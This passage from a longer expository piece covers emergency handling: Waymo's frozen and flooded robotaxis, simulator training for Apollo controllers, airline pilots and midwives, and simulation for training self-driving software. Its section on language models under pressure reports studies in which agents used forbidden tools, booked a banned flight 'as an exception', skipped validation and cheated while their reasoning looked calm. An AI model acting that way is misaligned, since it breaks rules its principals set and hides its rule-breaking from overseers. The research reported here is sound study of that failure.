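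The stopped cars can then make matters worse. Traffic can usually get round one car, but several in the same few streets may block traffic and one another. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and notes that clearing them may mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Smith also suggests that poor sorting of requests could make delays longer than the shortage of helpers alone would.

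Remote help can also disappear altogether. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. It is unclear how much lost communications contributed to the problems there, since Waymo blames the backlog.

Waymo paused the service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It also began giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also means relying more on the cars' own decisions. Autoland could have a similar problem if many aircraft needed it at once, because each one stops on a runway with its engines off, and the Denver-area airport closed for a single King Air.

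### Pressure on language models

Software based on a large language model may also have to choose between continuing and stopping, sometimes while a user insists that time is running out. Such pressure can make the software behave worse, depending on the kind of pressure.

Emotional wording alone has little effect on accuracy. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before questions from six standard tests. On school mathematics problems, a fearful sentence changed four models' accuracy by between +0.1 and −1.3 percentage points. Paraphrasing the problem as well reduced accuracy from about 95% to between 87% and 93%. These were single questions, so the results may not hold for long tasks.

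Asking a model to hurry can make it less accurate on hard problems. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), urgent wording shortened models' answers but barely changed their accuracy on easier tests. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues interrupted models partway through their written reasoning and asked them to answer faster. On hard mathematics and programming problems, some models stopped reasoning at once and gave a wrong answer. This behavior, which the researchers call "panic", accounted for over 90% of the new errors when the request came 30% of the way through the reasoning.

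A real deadline causes trouble even when no one mentions it, because the situation keeps changing while the model reasons. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), an agent with no limit on its reasoning acted too late in every episode at the highest time pressure. Capping the reasoning avoided lateness but led to more logical errors. An agent trained under gradually tighter deadlines won 45% more often than one using the next-best method. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a related result from Gaia2, a test with a simulated clock, in which models set to reason harder did worse on time-sensitive tasks.

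An LLM agent, a language model that acts in steps through tools and sees the results, may use a forbidden tool when the permitted one keeps failing. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a forbidden one for the same task. The safe tool always returned an error, and up to twelve messages then raised the pressure, for example through closer deadlines, larger financial losses or more senior senders. On average, the twelve models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. When asked, they said in over 99% of cases that the forbidden tool was not allowed.

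The runs with pressure also gave the models more opportunities to break the rule, since each message started another round. The exposure formula for rare events gives a rough check. A model with the same chance q of using the forbidden tool in each of 13 rounds would use it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^13.

| Model | Used forbidden tool, no pressure | Used it, with pressure | Expected from 13 rounds at the first rate |
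|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | Over 99% |

The last column is the most that repetition alone should produce, because a model is more likely to use the forbidden tool in some scenarios than in others, and extra rounds then add less. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeds it. Over 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a pressure message, which is further evidence that the messages mattered. Running the test with neutral reminders instead of pressure messages would separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition.

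Jiang and Tang (2026) found in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that breaking rules can help an agent finish its task. Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using air travel. After finding that every train would arrive too late, it decided to book a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, it refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

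These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer evidence also shows agents cutting corners. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tested agents with a simulated impatient business user. The agents mostly kept their position when the user openly disagreed, but they gave in every time the user pressed them to skip validation. However, only 24 attempts of all kinds could be scored.

Some of this looks like human stress, and emotion-related patterns inside the model may be part of the reason. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model repeatedly failed an impossible programming task. Artificially strengthening that pattern made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm. Strengthening the "calm"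 pattern made it cheat less. Anthropic thinks the model learned these patterns largely from human writing and does not claim that the model feels anything.

The comparison with people has limits. Stress can make a pilot forget a procedure, but the agents in *PropensityBench* could still state the rule they broke. Jiang and Tang also kept the urgent messages and failed attempts away from the part of the system that makes decisions, which would be hard to do for a pilot. This reduced the fall in rule-following from 0.224 to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.166 to 0.146 for GPT-4o.

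## Simulator training for pilots, clinicians and plant operators

Pilots, clinicians and plant operators use simulators to practise the first minutes of an emergency because they rarely get to do so in a real one. An airline pilot trains in a copy of the cockpit mounted on moving legs, and a nuclear operator in a copy of the plant's control room. Midwives and doctors may use a mannequin of a mother and baby. The value of simulator training depends on transfer of training, the degree to which practice in one setting improves performance in another.

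### One session, step by step

On 5 July 1969, 11 days before the launch of Apollo 11, NASA's mission controllers rehearsed the Moon landing. Like plant operators, they watched a complicated machine through instruments and had to decide when to stop. Their session had the same stages as a modern one, starting with the choice of scenario, followed by a briefing, the run, a debriefing and a repeat run.

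Richard Koos, the simulation supervisor, was in charge of the scenario. Kranz (1999), the flight director for the landing, said in a NASA interview that supervisors chose what to test by sitting in on the planning meetings and noting where people failed to agree, ran out of time or settled on a doubtful rule. They then wrote scenarios to test those weak points. Some scenarios lasted seconds and others hours.

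Instructors can brief trainees on the starting situation without telling them what will fail. The controllers did not know an alarm was coming. Kranz expected an easy day because the last runs before a mission were supposed to build confidence.

According to Hersch's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, Koos set off a computer alarm with the code 1201 partway through the simulated descent. The controllers had never seen such an alarm in training or studied what it meant. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, decided they had to abort the landing, and they did.

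They went into the debriefing believing they had done everything right. Koos told them they should have checked whether guidance, navigation and thrusters were still working and, if so, ignored the alarm instead of aborting. Kranz was furious, but he told Bales to write a set of rules for these alarms. Bales started that evening and phoned late at night to say Koos had been right.

The alarm meant that the computer had run short of working memory. NASA explains that each job needed one of seven small blocks of memory, and some jobs also needed one of five larger areas. Alarm 1201 meant no large area was free, and alarm 1202 meant no small block was. The computer could drop less important work and keep guiding the spacecraft.

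The next day, Koos put the controllers through four more hours of practice on program alarms.

Both alarms went off during the real descent on 20 July. Jack Garman, a computer specialist who supported Bales, later compared the spacecraft's master alarm to "having a fire alarm go off in a closet" (collectSPACE, 2016). Garman had already made a list of the computer's alarms. According to NASA, he knew at once that 1202 was only a warning of a temporary overload, and the landing went ahead.

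Bales aborted a simulated landing 15 days before the real one because of the same kind of alarm. During the drill, the controllers did not know what to do. Afterwards they worked out rules that covered program alarms in general, so they did not have to predict which one would occur or why. Nobody can know whether Bales would have aborted the real landing without the drill.

Hersch traces the real overload to radar data. Buzz Aldrin had wanted the computer to handle radar data from the lunar surface and from the orbiting command module at the same time, but nobody had built in that capability. Although the simulations exposed a gap in the controllers' knowledge, they never tested this capability fully enough to reveal that it was missing.

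A drill can also reveal a missing procedure. During training for Apollo 9, another supervisor asked Kranz's team why they had left the lunar module powered up during an emergency, using electricity they might need later. They had no good answer, so they began writing checklists for shutting down its equipment. Kranz called these checklists the first line of defence on Apollo 13, when the crew had to use the lunar module as a lifeboat.

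### Evidence-based training

Koos could design each session around one team and one mission. Airlines have to train far more people, and they have traditionally worked through a fixed list of failures and manoeuvres that regulators require.

NASA's *Training for Emergencies* includes comments from participants at a NASA symposium about problems with this approach. One wrote that their airline rushed crews through the required events, and that the crews then rushed when handling problems on real flights. Another described a book, passed from each class of new pilots at their airline to the next, that listed every examiner's questions and simulator scenarios. A third wrote: "We train for the event, not the situation." These anecdotes do not establish how common the problems were.

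In evidence-based training, trainers try to choose better scenarios by studying accidents, incident reports, data from ordinary flights and earlier training results to find out what crews have trouble with. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, published a manual on the method in 2013. Qualified pilots stay competent through scheduled practice called recurrent training, and Fletcher describes the method as a way to base this training on the needs of an airline's own operations.

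Trainers then define the general competencies crews need. Fletcher reviews eight of them: manual flying, flying with automation, situational awareness, problem solving and decision making, workload management, applying procedures, communication, and leadership and teamwork.

The particular failure matters less than what it makes the crew do. If a hydraulic system fails on the way to an airport where the weather is getting worse, the crew have to work out what they have lost, follow the right procedure, decide whether to go elsewhere and divide up the work. The following year, a trainer can exercise many of the same competencies with a sick passenger and a closed runway, so having memorised the answer to the hydraulic failure will help pilots little.

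Some fixed exercises remain. In ICAO's scheme, crews first fly a realistic scenario while an instructor assesses them. They then practise set manoeuvres that depend on well-rehearsed skills, such as handling an engine failure at take-off. The rest of the programme uses scenarios to develop the broader competencies.

The word "evidence" in the name refers mainly to evidence about what crews need to practise, rather than about whether the resulting training works. Fletcher searched the literature in 2015 and listed evaluation of training courses among the gaps, along with detailed definitions of the competencies.

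### Predictable and varied practice

Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots had trouble when familiar problems came in unfamiliar forms. In an experiment published in 2018, Landman and colleagues directly tested whether unpredictable training would help.

Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propeller engines, a model largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot made 14 practice runs, about half an hour of flying in total. Six runs were take-offs with an engine failure. In the other eight, the pilot approached a runway and flew along it at low height, with an engine failure in four runs and a rudder failure in four.

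Ten pilots practised in a predictable way. They did all the runs of one kind before starting the next, and the researchers told them beforehand what would fail and how to respond. The details of each failure changed very little from run to run.

The other ten pilots switched to a different kind of run after every two. Before the first run of each pair, they knew only that something would fail. Before the second, the researchers explained the failure and how to respond to it. The researchers also varied when the failure happened, which side it affected, and the wind, turbulence and visibility.

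The final test combined the failures in a way that neither group had practised. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Pilots then had to land at an airport they had not used before. Near landing speed, high power from the good engine would roll the aircraft harder than the controls could counter. A pilot could avoid this by landing faster or using less power, but the practice had not covered how to land in this situation.

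| Result in the final test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average surprise, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Average ease of understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.1 |

If the type of practice made no difference, a gap in successful landings at least this large would arise by chance in about one experiment in 180. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they lost control of the roll, which made the problem worse. The varied group were not significantly faster at naming the failures, so their advantage seems to have come from understanding what the failures meant for the landing.

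Landman and colleagues also checked whether the varied group were simply better pilots or more used to surprises. Before the main test, every pilot faced an unrelated problem, an airspeed indicator that gradually began to read too low. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified it or how surprised they were. Their manual skill was also similar when landing in a crosswind with a fixed rudder, both before and after the practice.

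Varied practice with engine and rudder failures helped pilots handle a new combination of those failures, but it gave no clear advantage in the airspeed test, which involved a different kind of fault. This suggests that the benefit has a limit, although with only ten pilots in each group, the researchers could have missed a small advantage.

The practice was brief and the test came soon afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether the advantage would last until a real emergency. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots to the predictable group to balance experience. Two of the three were instructors, so the move probably helped that group. The varied practice differed from the predictable practice in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether the unpredictability, the changing conditions or the mixed order mattered most.

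The varied group took longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the methods by how smoothly practice went might have chosen the worse one. Montague reports that Landman concluded varied and unpredictable scenarios give pilots practice at reframing, or replacing a mistaken understanding of the situation. Pilots who already know what will fail have little need to reframe.

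### Fidelity and negative training

Unpredictable practice can still do harm if the simulator responds wrongly. Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the real system and situation. A simulator can look and move convincingly but misrepresent something important. The result may be negative training, in which trainees learn a response that is wrong or dangerous in reality.

This may have contributed to the crash of American Airlines Flight 587. The Airbus A300 left New York on 12 November 2001 with 260 people on board, according to the NTSB. Shortly after take-off, it flew into the wake turbulence of another airliner. The first officer responded by pushing the rudder pedals alternately left and right.

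According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), after about seven seconds the air load on the tail fin was roughly twice the maximum that designers expected in service. The fin broke off and the aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board and five people on the ground.

American had trained the first officer to recover from extreme positions in flight. In one simulator exercise, the instructor told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet. The simulator then rolled the aircraft about 10 degrees one way and past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure it rolled that far, American had programmed the simulator, without the pilots' knowledge, to ignore their roll and rudder controls until the aircraft had banked 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed.

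The exercise greatly exaggerated what wake turbulence does to a large airliner. In pilots' reports of real encounters involving aircraft like the A300, the estimated bank was usually 30 degrees or less and never more than 60.

It also gave a false impression of the controls. They had no effect at first, so a pilot could push them to their limits without seeing any harm, and be ready to recover when they started working again. In a real A300 at that speed, a large rudder input swings the nose sideways and then, after a delay, produces a strong roll. A pilot confused by the delay may push the opposite pedal and make the motion worse.

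Six pilots repeated the exercise for the investigation in 2002. On the first attempt, all of them turned the control wheel fully and used the rudder. They then tried four prescribed methods, from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees with every method, so the exercise gave them little useful feedback on how much control to apply. The simulator's rudder pedals could also move further than those in the real aircraft at the same speed.

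The NTSB found that the first officer's unnecessary and excessive rudder inputs caused the tail to separate, and that parts of American's training programme and the aircraft's sensitive rudder controls contributed. The training cannot be the whole explanation, because two colleagues recalled the first officer overreacting to wake turbulence in 1997, and American's training video told pilots to use the rudder smoothly and in small amounts. But when one of those colleagues, a captain, questioned his use of the rudder, the first officer insisted that the programme had taught him to use it that way.

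American had received warnings about the programme. In May 1997, one of its own managers wrote that simulators did not accurately reproduce the aircraft's behaviour in some exercises and were very likely to give pilots false confidence. After the accident, American changed the roll exercise. Instructors began freezing the simulator in the unusual position and discussing it with the pilot before the recovery, and they stopped describing the exercise as a take-off behind a heavy jet.

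The NTSB's *AA587 findings* (2022), from the same investigation, state that simpler equipment may be better for this kind of awareness training, because a simulator without motion or a basic computer display is less likely to give pilots incorrect information.

A simulator has to be accurate about whatever the trainee is learning to judge or control, but more realism is not always an improvement. In childbirth, for example, pulling too hard on a baby can cause injury. Crofts, Draycott and colleagues developed a mannequin with gauges on the collarbones to measure the force of the pull, according to The Hospitalist's *How simulation can train, and refresh, physicians for critical OB events*. Staff can learn from that measurement even if the mannequin does not look very lifelike.

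### Effects on patients

Airline accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell whether a particular kind of simulator training prevents them. But some childbirth emergencies are common enough for researchers to compare what happens to patients before and after staff are trained.

One of these is shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head is born but a shoulder is stuck behind the mother's pubic bone. Staff have only minutes to free the baby. Pulling too hard can damage the brachial plexus, a group of nerves that control the arm. The Hospitalist cites a UK inquiry into deaths of babies after shoulder dystocia. In 66% of the deaths, the inquiry concluded that different management could reasonably have been expected to change the outcome.

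Southmead Hospital in Bristol introduced a one-day course on childbirth emergencies in 2000. The course trained different professions together and included a 30-minute practical session on shoulder dystocia. *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott, Crofts and colleagues, 2008) compared the hospital's records from 1996–99 with those from 2001–04. Among births with shoulder dystocia, the rate of brachial plexus injury fell from 7.4% to 2.3%, according to MDedge's *Management of Shoulder Dystocia*. The rate of all injuries to the baby fell from 9.3% to 2.3%.

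A longer study, *Prevention of brachial plexus injury*, added the years 2009–12. It covered 1,148 cases of shoulder dystocia over the three periods, according to 2 Minute Medicine's summary, *improved shoulder dystocia management and outcomes after training*. The hospital had about 6,000 births a year, so roughly one in 60 was a case. The hospital saw nearly two cases a week, but an individual midwife or doctor would have seen far fewer.

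These studies compare the same hospital at different times, so something other than the training may have caused the improvement. Training could also make staff more likely to recognise and record mild cases of shoulder dystocia. The injury rate per recorded case would then fall even if the number of injured babies stayed the same.

*Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* (2011) reports that at Jamaica Hospital in New York, the injury rate after shoulder dystocia fell from 30% to 10.67% after staff training. The rate across all vaginal births also fell by nearly two-thirds, from 0.40% to 0.14%, so a change in how staff recorded mild cases of shoulder dystocia cannot explain the result. The babies weighed less in the later period, but training was the only factor still associated with fewer injuries after statistical adjustment.

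The New York hospital's starting rate was four times Bristol's. Its staff may have recorded only the more serious cases, or the hospital may have had more room to improve. Either way, another hospital should not expect the same reduction.

THISTLE, a randomised trial in Scotland, had a less encouraging result. Maternity units introduced a course developed from the Bristol training at different times, so researchers could compare units that had started with those still waiting. They detected no effect on the main outcome, the proportion of full-term babies with a low Apgar score five minutes after birth. The Apgar score rates a newborn's condition from signs such as heart rate and breathing.

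The results may differ because the studies measured different things. In Bristol, shoulder dystocia occurred in about 1.6% of births. If training reduces nerve injuries from 7.4% to 2.3% of those cases, it prevents about 8 injuries per 10,000 births. A baby with an injured arm may still have a normal Apgar score, and many babies have low scores for reasons that emergency practice would not change. The Scottish trial could therefore have missed an improvement as large as Bristol's.

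The Bristol figures may also overstate the benefit. They come from a simple comparison of earlier and later years, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the training. The Scottish researchers adjusted for changes over time.

The quality of the training probably also differed. In Bristol, the team that developed the course worked at the hospital, which kept running it for more than a decade. The Scottish units had to set up their own courses. Some started earlier or later than planned, and what they taught varied widely. THISTLE is therefore a weaker test of the Bristol course at its best, but it better indicates the results a health service might get if it asked many hospitals to adopt the course.

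## Simulated rare events in the training of AI systems

Developers of self-driving cars use simulators for much the same reason airlines and hospitals do. The cars can gather far more driving experience than any person, but very little of it involves emergencies. In a simulator, engineers can create an emergency whenever they want and repeat it thousands of times with small changes.

### The curse of rarity

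Waymo reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. An event that occurs once in 10 million miles would have happened about 20 times over that distance. One that occurs once in 100 million miles would have happened about twice, with a 14% chance of never happening.

Even 20 events are hard to learn from when the rest of the data is so large. If the cars average 20 miles per hour and each event lasts ten seconds, the 20 events take up 200 seconds out of 10 million hours of driving, or about one second in every 180 million.

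Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why this is a problem for neural networks. At each step of training, an algorithm takes a batch of examples and works out how each one would change the network's parameters. These proposed changes are called gradients. The algorithm then averages them:

g = (1/n) Σ Y_i

Here n is the number of examples in the batch and Y_i is the gradient from example i. Liu and Feng consider the case where only safety-critical examples, such as crashes and near misses, carry useful information about safety. The gradients from ordinary examples cancel out on average but not exactly in any one batch, and the remainder is noise.

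Suppose, as a simplified case, that one training example in a million is safety-critical and always pushes a certain parameter up by 1, while every other example pushes it up or down by 1 at random. In a million examples, the critical one contributes +1. The random pushes typically add up to about 1,000 in one direction or the other, because the sum of n such pushes is usually around √n. The signal is therefore about a thousandth of the noise. More data helps, since the signal grows in proportion to n and the noise only in proportion to √n, but the two become equal only after a trillion examples.

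If developers could pick out only the critical examples, this noise would disappear. A hundred million examples would contain about 100 critical ones, and all of them would push the parameter the right way. Liu and Feng prove more generally that if critical examples make up a share ρ of the data, including the ordinary examples multiplies the variance of the estimated gradient (the square of its typical error) by at least 1/ρ. An event that is ten times rarer therefore makes the variance about ten times larger. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they define rarity as a logarithm.

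The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and that gradients are about as large in ordinary examples as in critical ones. Neither assumption is exactly true. For example, ordinary driving teaches a car to keep to its lane and stop at red lights, and some of that is useful in an emergency. Liu and Feng reply that the assumptions need to hold only roughly, and that the second is most plausible early in training, when the parameters are still close to random.

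Standard methods for unbalanced data, such as giving more weight to the rarer examples, usually work when common examples outnumber rare ones by up to about 1,000 to 1. According to Liu and Feng, the ratio in safety-critical driving tasks often exceeds a million to 1. It also rises as the car improves, because a safer car has fewer close calls to learn from.

In a preprint of the same work, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that the data needs to include near misses as well as car crashes, so that training can reward what worked and penalise what failed. Much of a crash recording may be useless, since the situation may have become dangerous only near the end.

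Liu and Feng propose three remedies, which developers can combine. They can collect or generate more data on rare events, build systems that generalise and reason better, or make critical events less frequent. In support of the second, Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, so it must be possible to learn without millions of examples.

Simulation is mostly used for the first remedy, but simulating more miles is not enough. In a simulator that reproduced ordinary traffic perfectly, things would go wrong as rarely as they do on the road. An event that occurs once in 10 million miles would occur only about 100 times in a billion simulated miles. Engineers therefore have to make such events much more common in the simulator than on the road. The University of Michigan (2023) reports that this approach can also make testing thousands of times faster.

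### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that can generate such events on request. A world model is a learned model that predicts or generates how a scene will unfold. Waymo contrasts its simulator with two other methods. Most simulation models in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data, so they have little information about situations its cars have never encountered. Other simulators reconstruct a recorded drive in three dimensions, but their images break down if the simulated car strays too far from the original route.

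The Waymo World Model is built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Genie 3 generates realistic 3D environments that a user can move through. It was pretrained on a very large and varied collection of videos. These did not have to come from self-driving cars, so they could include events such as tornadoes, which many people have filmed but few cars have recorded at close range.

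Waymo then trained the model further to produce the kind of data its cars receive. The cars have cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A video contains no lidar readings, so the model had to learn to generate readings that match the images. The driving software can then receive the same types of data from a simulated scene as from a real one.

Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change how the car drives, and the model generates what its sensors would have picked up. This lets them take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and test whether it could safely have gone first. They can also change the layout, including the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Finally, they can describe in words a different time of day, different weather or a whole new scene. A separate method converts ordinary dashcam footage into camera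 and lidar data. Waymo considers this the most realistic method because the scene comes from a real place.

Long scenes are harder to simulate because they need more computation and their quality is harder to maintain. Waymo developed a more efficient version of the model for long interactions, such as negotiating a narrow lane with another driver.

The scenes Waymo published include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water.

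Waymo describes these simulations as highly realistic and says they prepare its cars for rare situations before the cars encounter them on the road. The announcement supports these claims with videos but no measurements. Waymo does not report how closely the generated lidar data matches real data, or whether its cars handle real emergencies better after practising on generated ones. It says its driving system has covered billions of miles in virtual worlds, but that distance does not measure what the system learned.

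The announcement also leaves unclear how much Waymo uses the generated scenes for training and how much for testing. To measure transfer of training, Waymo could compare two versions of the driving software on recordings of real floods, one trained with generated floods and an otherwise identical one trained without them.

Videos probably teach a model what a flood looks like better than what it does to a car. Muddy water hides the road, so even a person watching often cannot tell how deep the water is or how strong the current is. A flood the model generates could therefore help a car recognise flood water without reliably showing what happens if the car drives in.

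### Randomised simulation

A system's policy, the learned rule by which it chooses actions, can come to rely on any detail that stays the same throughout training. Engineers can make the system less dependent on any single guess about the physical world by varying the guesses during training.

Suppose the simulated road always has the same grip. A car travelling at speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction between the tyres and the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 miles per hour on a dry road, with μ at 0.8, it needs about 20 metres. The policy could learn to brake hard 25 metres before an obstacle and never hit one. On a slippery road with μ at 0.4, the car would need 41 metres. If the policy still braked at 25 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 25 miles per hour.

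In randomised simulation, also known as domain randomisation, the simulator picks new values for details like this before each run. It might vary the grip, the weight of the car, the delay in the brakes, the lighting and the errors in the sensors. Training then looks for the policy that does best on average across all these versions of the world:

J(θ) = E_ξ[R(θ, ξ)]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, ξ for the settings of one run, and R for the policy's expected reward under those settings.

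If the friction coefficient μ varies between 0.3 and 0.9, a policy that always brakes at 25 metres will crash often, so training will move away from it. The system could instead learn to allow for the worst case and always brake at least 54 metres away, or to brake gently at first, estimate the grip from how the car responds, and adjust. Adjusting in this way wastes less time on dry roads, but the system can learn to do it only if it keeps some record of what has just happened.

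The engineers also have to choose the range, which may not cover the real road if it is too narrow. With too wide a range, the policy has to allow for conditions that never occur, and it may become so cautious that the car is of little use.

Varied practice helped the airline pilots in Landman's experiment in a similar way, but it gave them no clear advantage with a different kind of fault. Randomised simulation has the same limitation, since a car trained on solid roads with varying grip doesn't learn what to do when it starts to float. But the benefit may have different causes, since the pilots seem to have understood the failures better, while a policy may simply have learned to leave a wider margin.

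### The sim-to-real gap

A system usually performs worse in the real world than in simulation, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Sometimes the system has learned too little. In the more dangerous case, the machine form of negative training, it has learned a response that works only because the simulator is wrong.

The error in American Airlines' wake-turbulence exercise was that the simulator at first ignored the pilots' controls. An equivalent error for a self-driving car would be simulated drivers who always brake when another car cuts in front of them. Training would reward cutting in, because it would save time and never cause a crash in simulation, but some real drivers would not brake.

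Reinforcement learning is especially prone to exploiting errors in a simulator, because a reward counts the same whether it comes from good driving or from a simulator error. Over millions of runs, it can find errors that the engineers never noticed. A pilot with experience of real aircraft may notice when a simulator behaves unrealistically. Developers can give a self-driving car some of the same protection by also training it on real driving, but that includes few of the rare events.

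Simulators often model the behaviour of other road users inaccurately. Liu and Feng note that these errors create sim-to-real gaps, and that even a small error can be serious when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one pedestrian in a million suddenly steps into the road. If two in a million do so in the simulator, the error is only one in a million, but the event happens twice as often as in reality, and a car trained there may become too hesitant. If no simulated pedestrian ever steps out, the car gets no practice in responding.

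The same problem arises when engineers deliberately make rare events common in simulation. A self-driving car trained with a flood on every tenth simulated street may learn to expect floods too often. Developers can compensate by mixing in ordinary driving or giving each simulated emergency less weight, but they then need a reasonable estimate of how often the event really happens.

A simulator's accuracy is also hardest to check for rare events, which are the events developers most need to simulate. Engineers can compare simulated everyday traffic with recordings of millions of miles of driving, but they have few recordings of rare events and none of events their cars have never encountered. World models are also harder to correct than conventional simulators. In a conventional simulator, an engineer can look up the equation for tyre grip and correct it, but a world model's assumptions about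 grip are spread across its parameters.

### Robotaxis on flooded roads

Waymo knew that floods were a hazard before it published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac. *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) reports that the company paused its service in the city because of a flash flood warning.

On 20 April 2026, about two months after the World Model announcement, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood swept the car into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

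By this account, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. A more sensitive detector would not have helped, because the car already had the information it needed to stop. The filing does not give the cause of the defect, so it is unclear whether the car estimated the depth wrongly, followed a badly written rule or had learned the wrong behaviour.

The accident is also poor evidence about whether simulated floods help. Waymo could generate a flooded street in February, but it has not said that it trained its cars on such scenes before April. The scene it published showed still water in a cul-de-sac, while the defect in the filing concerns faster roads, where a car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane.

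Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the accident, and four days later its safety board decided on a recall. The filing, dated 6 May, covers 3,791 vehicles, none of which had to go to a garage. Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

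The temporary fix was an example of Liu and Feng's third remedy, because it made the cars less likely to encounter floods but no better at handling them. It depended on predicting where and when floods were likely, and that prediction failed in Atlanta on 20 May. More than two inches of rain fell there during the afternoon rush hour (AJC, 2026). An empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour before the company recovered it, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet, but it said the streets had flooded before the service issued any.

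Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", which leaves open whether its software stopped it or the water did. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* describes the car as having got stuck. A videographer for AJC spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute commute because another Waymo got stuck three times. The company paused its service in Atlanta for a week and also stopped service in Austin, Dallas and Houston. It had not carried passengers in San Antonio since late April.

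In the next serious flooding, Waymo's cars made the opposite error. On the morning of 18 November, water was spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street in San Francisco and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. A woman who filmed it said this was the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger reported that his car had pulled over at least ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. He guessed that too many people were calling at once, which would resemble the backlog during the power cut eleven months earlier.

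Waymo suspended its service across the Bay Area later that morning. It had followed the storm for hours and had already cut back its operations, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

Stopping was probably safer for the people inside the cars than driving on, but it made the traffic worse for everyone else. The stops do not show that Waymo had corrected the behaviour that caused the April accident, because the recall concerned faster roads and the cars stopped on city streets.

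The two errors suggest what simulated flood training would have to include. The car would need examples of both shallow and deep water, because a car trained only on floods too deep to cross could learn to stop at any large puddle, while one trained only on shallow floods could learn to drive through any flood. Liu and Feng's method similarly needs near misses as well as crashes. The simulated water would also have to slow, lift or push the car as real water does, and some scenes would need to show stopping causing problems, such as holding up a queue of traffic or blocking an ambulance.

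For now, Waymo relies mostly on keeping its cars out of the water. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company paused its service there again on 23 November, this time before the storms arrived. City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, so the pause may have inconvenienced few passengers. But cars in the depot gather no data about floods, which leaves engineers with little to check their simulations against. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, told TTNews that Waymo would probably need more simulation and a lot of real driving in these conditions, perhaps with a person supervising or at the wheel.

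## Emergency checklists and memorised actions

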